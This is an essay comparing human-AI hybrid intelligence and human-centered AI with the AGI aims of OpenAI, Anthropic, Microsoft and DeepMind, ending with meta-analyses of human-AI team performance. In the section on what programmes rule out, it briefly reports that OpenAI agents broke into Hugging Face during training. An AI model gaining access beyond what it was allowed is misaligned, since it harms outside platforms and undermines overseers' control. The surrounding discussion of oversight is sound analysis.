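# Should AI research aim at human–AI hybrid intelligence rather than autonomous AGI?

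## What hybrid intelligence and human-centered AI propose

The leading AI companies aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. OpenAI adds autonomy to the definition, describing AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other researchers, mostly at universities, want AI that works with people and extends what they can do. A Dutch consortium calls this aim hybrid intelligence, meaning human and machine intelligence combined to reach goals that neither could reach alone. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, calls his programme human-centered AI and asks designers to combine high automation with high human control.

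Augmentation means using AI to help a person do a task better than they would alone, while automation means using AI to do the task in their place. A translator who uses a language model to check her own draft is augmenting her work, whereas a publisher who has the model translate the whole book and prints the result is automating it. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human direction, and an AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions itself. Automation does not need much autonomy, as with a dishwasher, which automates a chore almost completely but makes almost no choices.

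### From symbiosis to software agents

The idea of pairing people with computers predates the widespread use of computers. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took his title from biology, where a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it cannot live without each other. In the spring and summer of 1957 he logged his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but machines could plainly do such work better than he could, so he proposed a division of labour. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers would test models against data and do the clerical work in between.

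Licklider thought human–computer symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do much military thinking by themselves from 1980, which he estimated left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it. He added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500", and thought those years would be the most creative in intellectual history. One of the founding texts of augmentation therefore treats it as temporary, and does not supply the argument needed to make it a permanent aim.

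Douglas Engelbart, at the research institute SRI, turned the idea into a research programme. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defines its goal as raising a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. Engelbart thought researchers should improve the whole system of a trained person with their artifacts, their language (the concepts into which they divide the world) and their methods of work. A better computer changes only the artifacts, though he expected an improvement in one part to lead to improvements in the others. He gave the example of an architect who designs a hillside building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk", which works out, among many other things, that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

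By the 1990s the question had become how much initiative software should take. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records a debate on this between Shneiderman and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, held at two conferences that year. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users see the objects they are working on, act on them by pointing, get a response within a tenth of a second and can undo what they did. Maes defended software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and act for the user in the background. One of her agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand CDs. The owner set an asking price of $12, a minimum of $9 and a deadline of two months, and the program negotiated the sale.

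Shneiderman's best argument was that people who can see what they are doing and predict the result will take responsibility for it, whereas talk of intelligent agents suggests that the computer is responsible and excuses programmers and operators. He also argued that people can notice unexpected patterns by eye. When his group plotted 4,700 juvenile justice cases on one screen, they saw odd lines that they took for a bug, but the lines represented young people arrested together in drug raids. He doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to look for that pattern.

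Maes replied that people with too much to do have to delegate. The Web was huge, disorderly and always changing, she argued, and most of its new users had no training. She said she would not want to repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

Shneiderman and Maes agreed on more than the title of the debate suggests. Maes called the two approaches complementary, since an agent still needs a good interface and users must be able to understand the agent and take back control. Shneiderman said that her last slide could have been his, and conceded "half a point" on adaptive algorithms, which he welcomed behind the interface as long as what the user sees stays predictable. Maes attributed much of their remaining disagreement to the fact that he worked with professionals and well-ordered data while she worked with amateurs and the Web. She also deliberately chose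 tasks in which errors did little harm, because she thought it very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. AI companies now sell agents for work where a mistake does far more harm than a bad film recommendation, so her defence of delegation needs further argument before it applies to those agents.

### The Dutch research agenda

Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) took up the cooperative side of this history in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*. They define hybrid intelligence as people and machines combining their abilities, so that the machine strengthens human thinking rather than replacing it and together they reach goals "unreachable by either humans or machines alone". The last condition is strict. A spell-checker augments a writer, for example, but the writer could have found the errors with more time. Researchers have to test by experiment whether a person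 and an AI together outperform either one alone.

They base their case on the complementary weaknesses of people and machines. Machines, they argue, already surpassed people at many pattern recognition and optimisation tasks but lacked general world knowledge, common sense and the ability to collaborate, adapt and explain themselves. People collaborate well but handle probabilities badly, favour the short term and look for evidence that confirms what they already think. The authors derive four research challenges from these differences.

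Collaborative systems need what psychologists call a theory of mind: a model of what someone else believes and wants, including what that person believes about you. One research question is how to design a computational version that can plan joint work between people and artificial agents. Adaptive systems have to keep learning after deployment because teams, tasks and preferences change, so another question is how they can absorb such changes without relearning everything. The authors admit that a system that keeps changing is harder to keep safe and harder to explain, and they suggest constraining what it may learn.

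On responsibility, researchers ask how best to verify an agent's architecture and behaviour to establish the limits within which it acts ethically. For explainable systems, they also ask how to evaluate the quality of an explanation. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they want one or two causes rather than the whole chain.

An early result from the programme illustrates the last challenge. The University of Groningen's *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence* (2023) describes how Cor Steging and Bart Verheij formalised a rule of Dutch law on compensation for damages, generated data from it and trained a machine-learning model on the data. The model mostly gave the right answers but had not recovered the structure of the rule. Verheij concluded that humans have to stay in the loop for now. The experiment supports the narrower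 claim that a good score does not show that a model has learned the rule behind the answers. A person in the loop helps only if they can tell whether the model has learned that rule.

In one of the agenda's three example applications, a scientist at a pharmaceutical company wants to know whether a compound might slow the degeneration of nerve cells. A virtual assistant searches dozens of databases, scans the recent literature, emails researchers who wrote relevant papers (except those who work for competitors) and consults the system of a sister laboratory in China. The scientist and the assistant then go through the findings together and conclude, in a day instead of weeks, that others have already tested the compound without success.

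The scientist in this story could have done everything alone, only more slowly. The assistant is also a full AI agent, which chooses and carries out a long series of actions. So the Dutch programme does not oppose autonomous systems, and a laboratory could accept its closing demand and still build AGI. Akata and colleagues argue that AI research "should include the quest for systems that collaborate with people" and should not focus mainly on systems that replace them.

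The Dutch Research Council funds the work through a ten-year grant. Frank van Harmelen of VU Amsterdam leads the resulting Hybrid Intelligence Centre with colleagues from six other Dutch universities. Its projects range from lifestyle advice for people with diabetes to a camera that microsurgeons could direct by voice. The centre also started a conference series on hybrid human-artificial intelligence. The first conference was in Amsterdam, followed by Munich and Malmö, and the organisers then chose Pisa.

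*How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*, a VU Amsterdam interview from about halfway through the grant, singles out a Google DeepMind program that collaborates with scientists as a development that came faster than expected. The centre was working on something similar, so one of the companies pursuing AGI had moved quickly into the research programme's showcase application. Van Harmelen also said in the interview that AI could not yet formulate new hypotheses or design new experiments, but AI systems now do both.

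Some of the premises of 2020 are also out of date. Akata and colleagues called AI systems "idiots savants", expert within a very narrow range, and said they lacked world knowledge and common sense. Neither description fits current language models, since a single model can draft a contract, debug a program and discuss a diagnosis. This matters because Akata and colleagues wanted human experts in the loop partly to stop people from using a narrow system outside its competence. Users can still overestimate a broad system, but the limits of its competence are harder to identify. Their concern with responsibility has held up better, because somebody has to answer for a decision however capable the machine is.

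### Shneiderman's two dimensions

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) ranks Shneiderman's work as the most forceful modern statement of Engelbart's vision. Shneiderman argues against a scale of automation that two engineers, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, drew up in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 5 it carries out a suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human. On such a scale, more automation always means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argued that this trade-off arises only because the scale has a single dimension, and he put automation and human control on separate axes. He illustrated the idea with everyday devices and four designs for delivering pain relief in hospital.

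| Human control | Automation | Everyday device | Design for pain relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Mousetrap | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine |
| High | Low | Bicycle | The patient squeezes a trigger; a lockout prevents overdose |
| Low | High | Airbag | A machine varies the dose by time of day, activity and body sensors |
| High | High | Digital camera | The patient squeezes a trigger, software sets a safe dose, and staff monitor the devices from a control centre |

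The camera sets focus and exposure and corrects for a shaking hand, but the user can preview the picture and touch the screen to move the focus. Shneiderman knew the example had limits. Control depends on what the user knows as well as on what the device allows. At one of the 1997 debates, a colleague took photographs with his autofocus camera without knowing that it focused on the centre of the frame, and almost none were usable.

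He thinks designers should often, but not always, aim for both high control and high automation. An airbag has to deploy too quickly for a person to approve it, and people ride bicycles partly for the satisfaction of mastering them. He also warns that too much of either control or automation is dangerous. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes, which is why a self-cleaning oven locks its door above 600°F. His example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose anti-stall software relied on a single sensor. The designers left the software out of the manual, and the pilots had no training in overriding it.

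Shneiderman's 2022 book on human-centered AI turns the framework into four metaphors for designers. Supertools, such as the Bloomberg terminal used by financial traders, extend a skilled person's abilities. Tele-bots, such as the Mars rovers and surgical robots, perform distant or delicate tasks under human direction. Active appliances, such as dishwashers, run a routine the user has chosen. Control centres let staff supervise many machines at once. Shneiderman prefers most of these to a rival metaphor, and HFES's *Book Review* lists the rivals as the intelligent agent, the robot teammate and the system with "assured autonomy". The four metaphors do not fully match the framework. In a 2021 slide deck, Shneiderman counts the implanted pacemaker as an active appliance, but his 2020 paper groups it with the airbag, among devices that leave the user little control.

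Shneiderman considers research that imitates human abilities valuable as science, but he thinks designers go wrong when they carry that goal over into products. His main reason is that operators have to watch an autonomous machine without being able to tell what it will do next, so they spend more effort and often perform worse. He cites accidents including the 737 MAX crashes, Patriot missiles that brought down friendly aircraft in the Iraq War, and trading algorithms that lost billions of dollars in minutes. In his lecture slides, he adds that only humans are legally and morally liable. He also stresses there that computers have sensors, databases and mechanical power unlike anything in a person, which a designer who sets out to copy people is likely to neglect.

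Some of these reasons are stronger than others. A list of accidents does not show how often people would have failed in the same role, and the 737 MAX case is evidence against hidden automation more than against autonomy itself. In a 2021 essay, Shneiderman went further and urged readers to reject the idea that autonomous machines can exceed or replace human intelligence in any meaningful sense, partly because machine learning lacks common sense. That premise, like the Dutch one, is now dated, but the argument from liability does not depend on it.

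A more serious difficulty is that Shneiderman often writes "automation/autonomy" as if the two were one quantity, though they seem to affect human control differently. High automation is compatible with high control when a machine runs a routine that its user chose. Autonomy is action without human direction, so more of it would seem bound to reduce control. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) relabels the automation axis as autonomy and still treats high levels of both autonomy and control as the ideal. But the paper's own warning example, high-speed trading that could upset a market before humans can react, shows how hard it is to achieve both.

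A reviewer in The New Atlantis noticed a related shift in the book's treatment of cars. Shneiderman expects drivers to need less control over time, while regional centres modelled on air traffic control do more of the supervising. Humans would still be in control, but from the centres rather than the car. Shneiderman himself points out that nobody yet has objective measures of control or autonomy, so a designer can place almost any system in the top right corner, where human control and automation are both high.

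The best reply starts from another of Shneiderman's examples, the elevator. Riders press a button, see it light up and watch the floor numbers change. An algorithm decides which car to send, and no one minds, because no one wanted to make that choice. A person can keep control of the goal, the limits and the emergency stop while the machine makes the smaller decisions. Shneiderman makes this concrete by giving designers tests of whether users can understand the system, predict it and reverse what it does. The reply works for elevators because a shaft is a standardised place where little can happen. It is weaker for an agent that works for hours on an open-ended task, where much of the agent's value is that the user doesn't have to foresee each step.

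### Partners or tools

The two programmes disagree about whether machines should be partners to the people who use them. Akata and colleagues discuss the obstacles to "promoting machines from tools to partners". Shneiderman writes that "computers are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". He names as his opponents Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who design robots around how robot and operator depend on each other. Akata and colleagues cite work by Johnson's team as a success, because a group using the team's method took second place in a robotics contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

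A single second-place finish is weak evidence for partnership. Shneiderman's evidence against it is no stronger, since much of it consists of products that failed to sell. In 1997 he counted natural-language interfaces among the failures, but chatbots have since succeeded. The robotics researcher Angelique Taylor reviewed his book in *AI Designed With Humans in Mind* (2022). She agreed with much of it but objected to treating computers only as tools. She argued that robots can physically do things that people cannot, and that his principles could apply to them too.

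Some of the disagreement is about terminology. A program could warn a doctor that she is clinging to her first diagnosis, which is the kind of help Akata and colleagues want in their Dutch research agenda, without being called a colleague. The disagreement over reciprocity is harder to resolve. Akata and colleagues want artificial agents to recognise the social traits that make people cooperate, and to use that knowledge to make people collaborate more readily. Shneiderman objected in 1997 that humanlike interfaces deceive users and weaken their sense of responsibility. His objection is hardest to dismiss when a system is built to influence its user's willingness to cooperate. The Dutch agenda also leaves open who would be liable for what such a partnership does.

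## Why the leading companies pursue AGI, and what they mean by augmentation

The leading AI companies also say that their work will extend what people can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind expect AGI to make expertise cheap and to speed up science. OpenAI also expects AGI to help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to "flood the world with intelligence" and make it "too cheap to meter", as Fortune (2026) reported in March. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) gives everyday uses for it, such as making sense of a medical bill, caring for an ageing parent or starting a small business. Many people who need this kind of help cannot pay a professional for it. But the argument depends on the system being fairly autonomous. If a lawyer has to check every answer, the number of lawyers still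 limits how many people get advice. An assistant for lawyers would therefore lower the price much less than a system that people could rely on without a lawyer.

Demis Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010 with a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He told a Stanford audience that the plan had gone "unbelievably well", according to McDowell (2026), and he now wants to build "the ultimate tool for science". That goal doesn't rule out autonomous AI, since a system that solves problems by itself is still a tool to whoever owns it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes of "powerful AI" instead of AGI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defines it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with the computer and internet access of a person working remotely. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he estimated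 that such systems could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years.

The alignment argument starts from the difficulty of the research. Altman and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, say their staff will need AI systems working alongside them to test ideas and find mistakes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, adds that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. But such a researcher would also speed up development of the systems that need aligning, and people would have to know that its safety work was sound. OpenAI accepts part of this objection, admitting in the post that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

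Competition is another motive. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI affects society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anthropic has long made the similar argument that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among those building it. A company could join the race for these reasons even if it thought augmentation was a better aim than AGI.

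### How OpenAI's wording changed

In its Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. This would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, put more weight on who holds the technology. He wanted "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", because the alternative was a few companies controlling superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, read the document as a move away from AGI and noticed that the promise to step aside was missing. The omission matters more than the apparent move away from AGI, because "truly general AI" is AGI by another name and the document repeats OpenAI's mission to make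 AGI benefit everyone. Altman neither renewed nor withdrew the promise, though he did expect periods when OpenAI would have to work with other AGI projects on safety before going further.

About six weeks later, Altman and Pachocki wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous. In their plan, people would set the direction, make the trade-offs and decide what is worth doing. Yet the first of the plan's three goals is an automated AI researcher, followed by a faster-growing economy and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes this as a retreat from OpenAI's October 2025 goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In June, the company expected only that AI might do "a significant fraction" of its research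 by then, "in tandem" with its staff.

In September OpenAI dropped the more modest wording and reported strong progress towards "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028", although one that works under human supervision. By its own measurements it had already built a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) described the next step as a system that could set its own research questions with less supervision. If that description is right, the system would take over part of the role that the June plan reserved for people. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, but this describes only how it works in 2026.

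In the June plan's main analogy, Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America, where pumps and appliances relieved families of some of their hardest daily work. This is automation, but OpenAI treats it as an increase in human capability because people with fewer chores can do more with their lives.

Shneiderman and the Dutch researchers ask whether a person does a particular task better with the machine, whereas OpenAI asks whether people achieve more of what they want overall. OpenAI's aim is reasonable, since few people with a washing machine would go back to washing clothes by hand. But it sets no limit on how many tasks machines take over, and it is less reassuring when someone does the task for a living.

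### Humanist superintelligence

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, offers the company vision closest to human-centered AI. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) promises an AI companion for everyone who wants one, expert medical diagnosis available everywhere and help producing cheap, clean energy. The systems would mostly work in particular domains, with "real restrictions on autonomy", and would remain subordinate to people. In *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision*, published the same day, Suleyman (2025) describes AI that "amplifies human potential, not replaces it".

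His main reason is that nobody he has met can explain how people would control a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to control such systems permanently. He expects a series of specialised systems to be easier to contain. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he called a superintelligence that people could hardly contain or align "the anti-goal".

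Suleyman also told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that developers will have to give up some capability to keep people in control. For instance, people need to control models in language they understand, which may rule out more efficient ways for models to work. Albergotti suspected a business motive too, since Microsoft's corporate customers would be happy with average intelligence if it were extremely reliable. That motive makes Microsoft's commitment to human control more credible, because the company could profit from keeping it.

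Suleyman's medical example is less reassuring. He reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 per cent of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* sets its readers, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at most. He presents the system as extra support for clinicians. But the system scored 85 per cent on its own, which does not show how well a doctor would do with its help. If the gap held up in ordinary practice, hospitals would have to ask what doctors were adding to the diagnosis.

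His forecasts are harder still to reconcile with amplifying people. In a *Financial Times* interview in February 2026, Suleyman predicted that most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months" (quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*). *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he described superintelligence as his core mission in the same interview. By June he said he expected AI to help office workers complete tasks rather than replace them, a change that Tech.co's *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* called backtracking. Windows Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* contrasted this with Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella's recent suggestion to treat AI agents like human employees.

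The two statements are partly compatible. A job contains many tasks, so an accountant could keep her job even if software took over half of her tasks. But if AI fully automates a task, it does that task in her place, and it is hard to see how that amplifies her ability to do it. Suleyman could answer that he was predicting what the industry would do, not stating what Microsoft wanted. But Microsoft is one of the largest sellers of software for this work, so its choices will help decide whether the prediction comes true.

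### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about how many decisions people should hand to machines. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say a common view inside Anthropic is that humanity should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. Critics worry that handing over some decisions will lead people to hand over more.

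Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei argued that people would want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though society would need time to adapt. He argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He also predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to the humans in them. *Machines of Loving Grace* sketched one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

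Rival executives objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he considered handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He thought giving AI more agency in such work was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting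 on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). He was also open to limiting AI that builds the next AI systems, and to slowing or stopping some deployments to give people time to adjust to losing jobs.

The two CEOs' positions were closer than the headlines suggested. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Altman had also called a gradual handover of society to AI a "terrible idea" earlier that month. Both men reject government by AI, and both run companies that sell systems for automating increasingly long tasks.

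Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for cars and drugs but does not hold in some of his own examples. Choosing a target is a task but also a use of state power, and distributing a society's resources is governance on almost any definition. His reply cited earlier essays and interviews arguing for democratic oversight but, as The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), did not address the remarks that had started the argument. It is therefore unclear whether he would still defend all of them.

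Amodei also accused some rivals of repeating slogans such as "human control and agency" and "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products. Constantin reports that Suleyman sided with him against the slogans. As a competitor, Amodei has an interest in making this accusation, but readers can check it against the rivals' products.

### Is augmentation only a new name?

A real commitment to augmentation should affect how a programme measures success, who can set a system's goals and overrule it, and which systems the programme declines to build.

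The Dutch programme sets the strictest standard for measurement, because it judges the person and the machine together against each of them alone. Shneiderman's tests for designers also concern the people using a system. The companies mostly define their goals by the AI's performance, as in OpenAI's Charter, Amodei's comparison with Nobel Prize winners and Suleyman's diagnostic scores. OpenAI does track some results for people using AI, such as the number of experiments each researcher runs. It also states in its principles that users should be able to accomplish "increasingly valuable tasks", but gives no measure for this. Its dated targets, the research intern and the automated researcher, describe what a machine can do.

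Every programme calls for human control, but they differ on who should have it. In Shneiderman's design for pain relief, it belongs to the patient and the hospital staff. OpenAI's own staff decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and Altman also wants democratic processes to make the key decisions about AI. Such institutional control can be valuable without giving the individual user much say. The owner of a personal AGI could presumably choose its goals, but OpenAI has not explained how the owner would follow the AGI's work closely enough to correct it.

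The programmes differ most in what they rule out. Shneiderman rejects both machines designed as teammates and automation that hides what it is doing. The Dutch researchers rule out very little, and one of their own examples is a full AI agent. Among the companies, Microsoft sets the clearest limit. Suleyman says he will not build an unbounded superintelligence with a high degree of autonomy, but he does not say how much autonomy is too much, so the promise is difficult to check. Amodei rejects government by AI but not AGI itself.

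OpenAI's refusals depend on safety conditions. The company has written that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them reliably. It has acted on similar conditions at least once, pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August it placed further security restrictions on its Astra models, and the computing power devoted to them fell by 59 per cent in a week. Extra work on other models offset about 85 per cent of the fall, so the overall volume of training was almost unchanged.

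The charge of rebranding is therefore largely fair to OpenAI, which talks about augmentation to describe who should benefit from AGI but changes little about what it builds. The charge is less fair to Microsoft, provided that the company keeps Suleyman's limits on autonomy under commercial pressure. It is wrong about Shneiderman, whose rules would lead to different products. It is partly fair to the Dutch programme, which measures success differently but could accept many of the same agents.

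Other institutions use "human-centered" more loosely. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy launched Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI in 2019. It supports work on augmenting people, on AI's effects on society, and on machines inspired by human intelligence, an approach that Shneiderman thinks misleads designers. The institute's programme is too broad to have a single measure of success, and the institute leaves questions of control to each project. Before releasing grant money, it requires applicants to explain the risks their work poses to society and how they will reduce them. This review can change a project, but it does not exclude autonomous systems as a class.

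The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and its rules on human control are the most detailed. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

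The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act bans some uses, including social scoring and some forms of manipulation, but it does not ban AGI. It also does not require anyone to check whether the overseer and the system together make better decisions than either would alone. An employer could meet the oversight rule with a recruiter who can overrule the software but rarely sees a reason to.

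### Merging people with AI

Some technology leaders have proposed a closer union between people and machines. In a 2017 blog post called *The Merge*, Altman argued that this union had already begun, because phones and social media were steering what people did and felt. He wrote that a merger might involve electrodes in the brain or simply a very close friendship with a chatbot. He thought merging was probably the best available outcome, because two species that both wanted to dominate the planet would come into conflict. In January 2026, OpenAI invested in Merge Labs, a brain-interface company that Altman had co-founded.

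Elon Musk helped found Neuralink in 2016 for a related reason. People take in information quickly through their eyes but put it out slowly by typing or speaking, so Musk fears that a superintelligent machine would leave them behind. He hopes a fast link between brain and computer would let them keep up. Mills reported during the November dispute that Musk has also predicted that superintelligence will make humans "like pet Labradors".

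Brain implants remain far from this goal. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received his implant in January 2024 and used it to move a cursor and play chess by thought. The company had about twenty people in its trials by early 2026. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported an implant that turned the attempted speech of a man with motor neurone disease into text with about 97 per cent of the words correct. His speech had become very hard to understand, and the implant let him hold conversations again, but at roughly 32 words a minute, compared with around 150 for ordinary English speech. Restoring a lost ability greatly benefits the patient, but it does not show that implants can help healthy people keep pace with machines.

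A merger is also a different aim from Shneiderman's. Even Licklider's symbiosis joined two separate partners, like the fig tree and its insect. Shneiderman's idea of control depends on that separation, because the photographer can look at the camera's preview, reject it and put the camera down. Present implants mostly read signals from the brain and don't affect the person's judgement. An implant that also shaped a person's thoughts would influence the judgement they needed to overrule it.

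## Do people and AI do better together, and will people stay involved?

Researchers call it synergy when a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, which is the result the Dutch programme requires. Augmentation, in which a person does better with the AI than without it, is easier to achieve. A weak chess player who copies a computer's moves plays far better than before, but no better than the computer would alone.

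### What the experiments found

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled the results of 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. Thomas Malone of MIT argued in his 2018 book *Superminds* that groups of people and computers can think better than either could before, so the disappointing part of the result comes from a team that includes a supporter of human–AI collaboration.

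The review compares performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. Dividing by the spread lets researchers combine experiments that measured accuracy with ones that measured speed. Across 1,955 of these differences between groups, people with AI outperformed people alone by g = 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70 per cent of people without it.

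Only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. In those experiments, teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = -0.35). A 2024 review by the same researchers, which covered mostly older, non-generative AI, found g = -0.23. That figure falls within the new estimate's margin of error (-0.52 to -0.18), so there is no good evidence that collaboration has become worse. It is more surprising that collaboration has not clearly improved, since people can question a language model about its answer and could not do that with most earlier systems.

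Results varied a great deal between experiments. People gained most from AI when it performed better than they did, as we would expect if they were mostly adopting its better answers. Teams also came closer to synergy, and people gained more, when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as Licklider proposed in 1960. This finding is only a lead for further research, because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

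The finding on synergy comes from 54 experiments. Excluding eight with unusual results reduced the shortfall to -0.20, which was still statistically significant. All the experiments came from peer-reviewed papers, and because publication is slow, many probably used models well behind those of late 2026. The pooled figures also don't measure how people's skills change over time.

People and AI agents divided the work of the review itself, with the agents doing most of it. The agents screened 15,495 records, chose the papers and extracted the numbers, while the authors wrote the rules and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent built on another company's model agreed with 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include.

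### When a team can beat its stronger member

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what synergy requires when a question has two possible answers. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the team keeps any answer on which both agree. The team's answer then differs from the AI's only when the person overrules it. Each overruling either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right one, so the team beats the AI if and only if the person overrules it correctly more often than mistakenly. When the person is more accurate, the same reasoning applies to the cases in which they defer to the AI.

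Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical datasets. In each study, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The counts below come from two of these studies.

| | Knee scans | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' accuracy alone | 76% | 77% |
| AI's accuracy alone | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy together | 77% | 80% |
| Doctor kept own answer, AI was wrong | 202 | 954 |
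| Doctor kept own answer, AI was right | 238 | 251 |
| Doctor switched to AI's answer, AI was right | 46 | 827 |
| Doctor switched to AI's answer, AI was wrong | 21 | 540 |

In the knee study, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, so the result depended on how well they overruled it. They overruled it correctly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, and the team scored three points below the AI alone. In the endoscopy study, the doctors were more accurate, so the result depended on how well they accepted correction. They switched to a right answer 827 times and to a wrong one 540 times, and scored three points higher than they had without the AI. Doctors in both studies occasionally abandoned an answer that the AI had confirmed, so the assumption about agreed answers did not hold exactly, but those changes account for only about a fifth of the gain in endoscopy. The endoscopy study used a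 real AI, while the knee study used a simulated one, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a working product.

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, and in all three the doctors were at least slightly more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate. Doctors in those four studies still kept their own answer in at least two-thirds of disagreements with the AI, including 440 of 507 in the knee study. This suggests that they corrected the AI often but could not tell when it needed correcting. Campagner and colleagues, who report these counts, instead attribute the lack of synergy to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

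Campagner and colleagues suggest slowing users down so that they think before accepting the AI's advice, and telling them how reliable the AI is on the case in front of them. The second suggestion fits these results better, because doctors who already reject most of the AI's advice need a reason to accept more of it.

A team also needs its members to make different mistakes. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) study rules that combine two finished answers according to each member's confidence. They prove that no such rule can beat the better member if the two members' errors overlap too much. They give the example of two radiologists who trained at the same institution and share its blind spots. The proof does not cover conversations in which the members reach an answer that neither had at the start, and much of the collaboration the Dutch researchers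 want is of this kind.

### What stronger AI leaves for people to add

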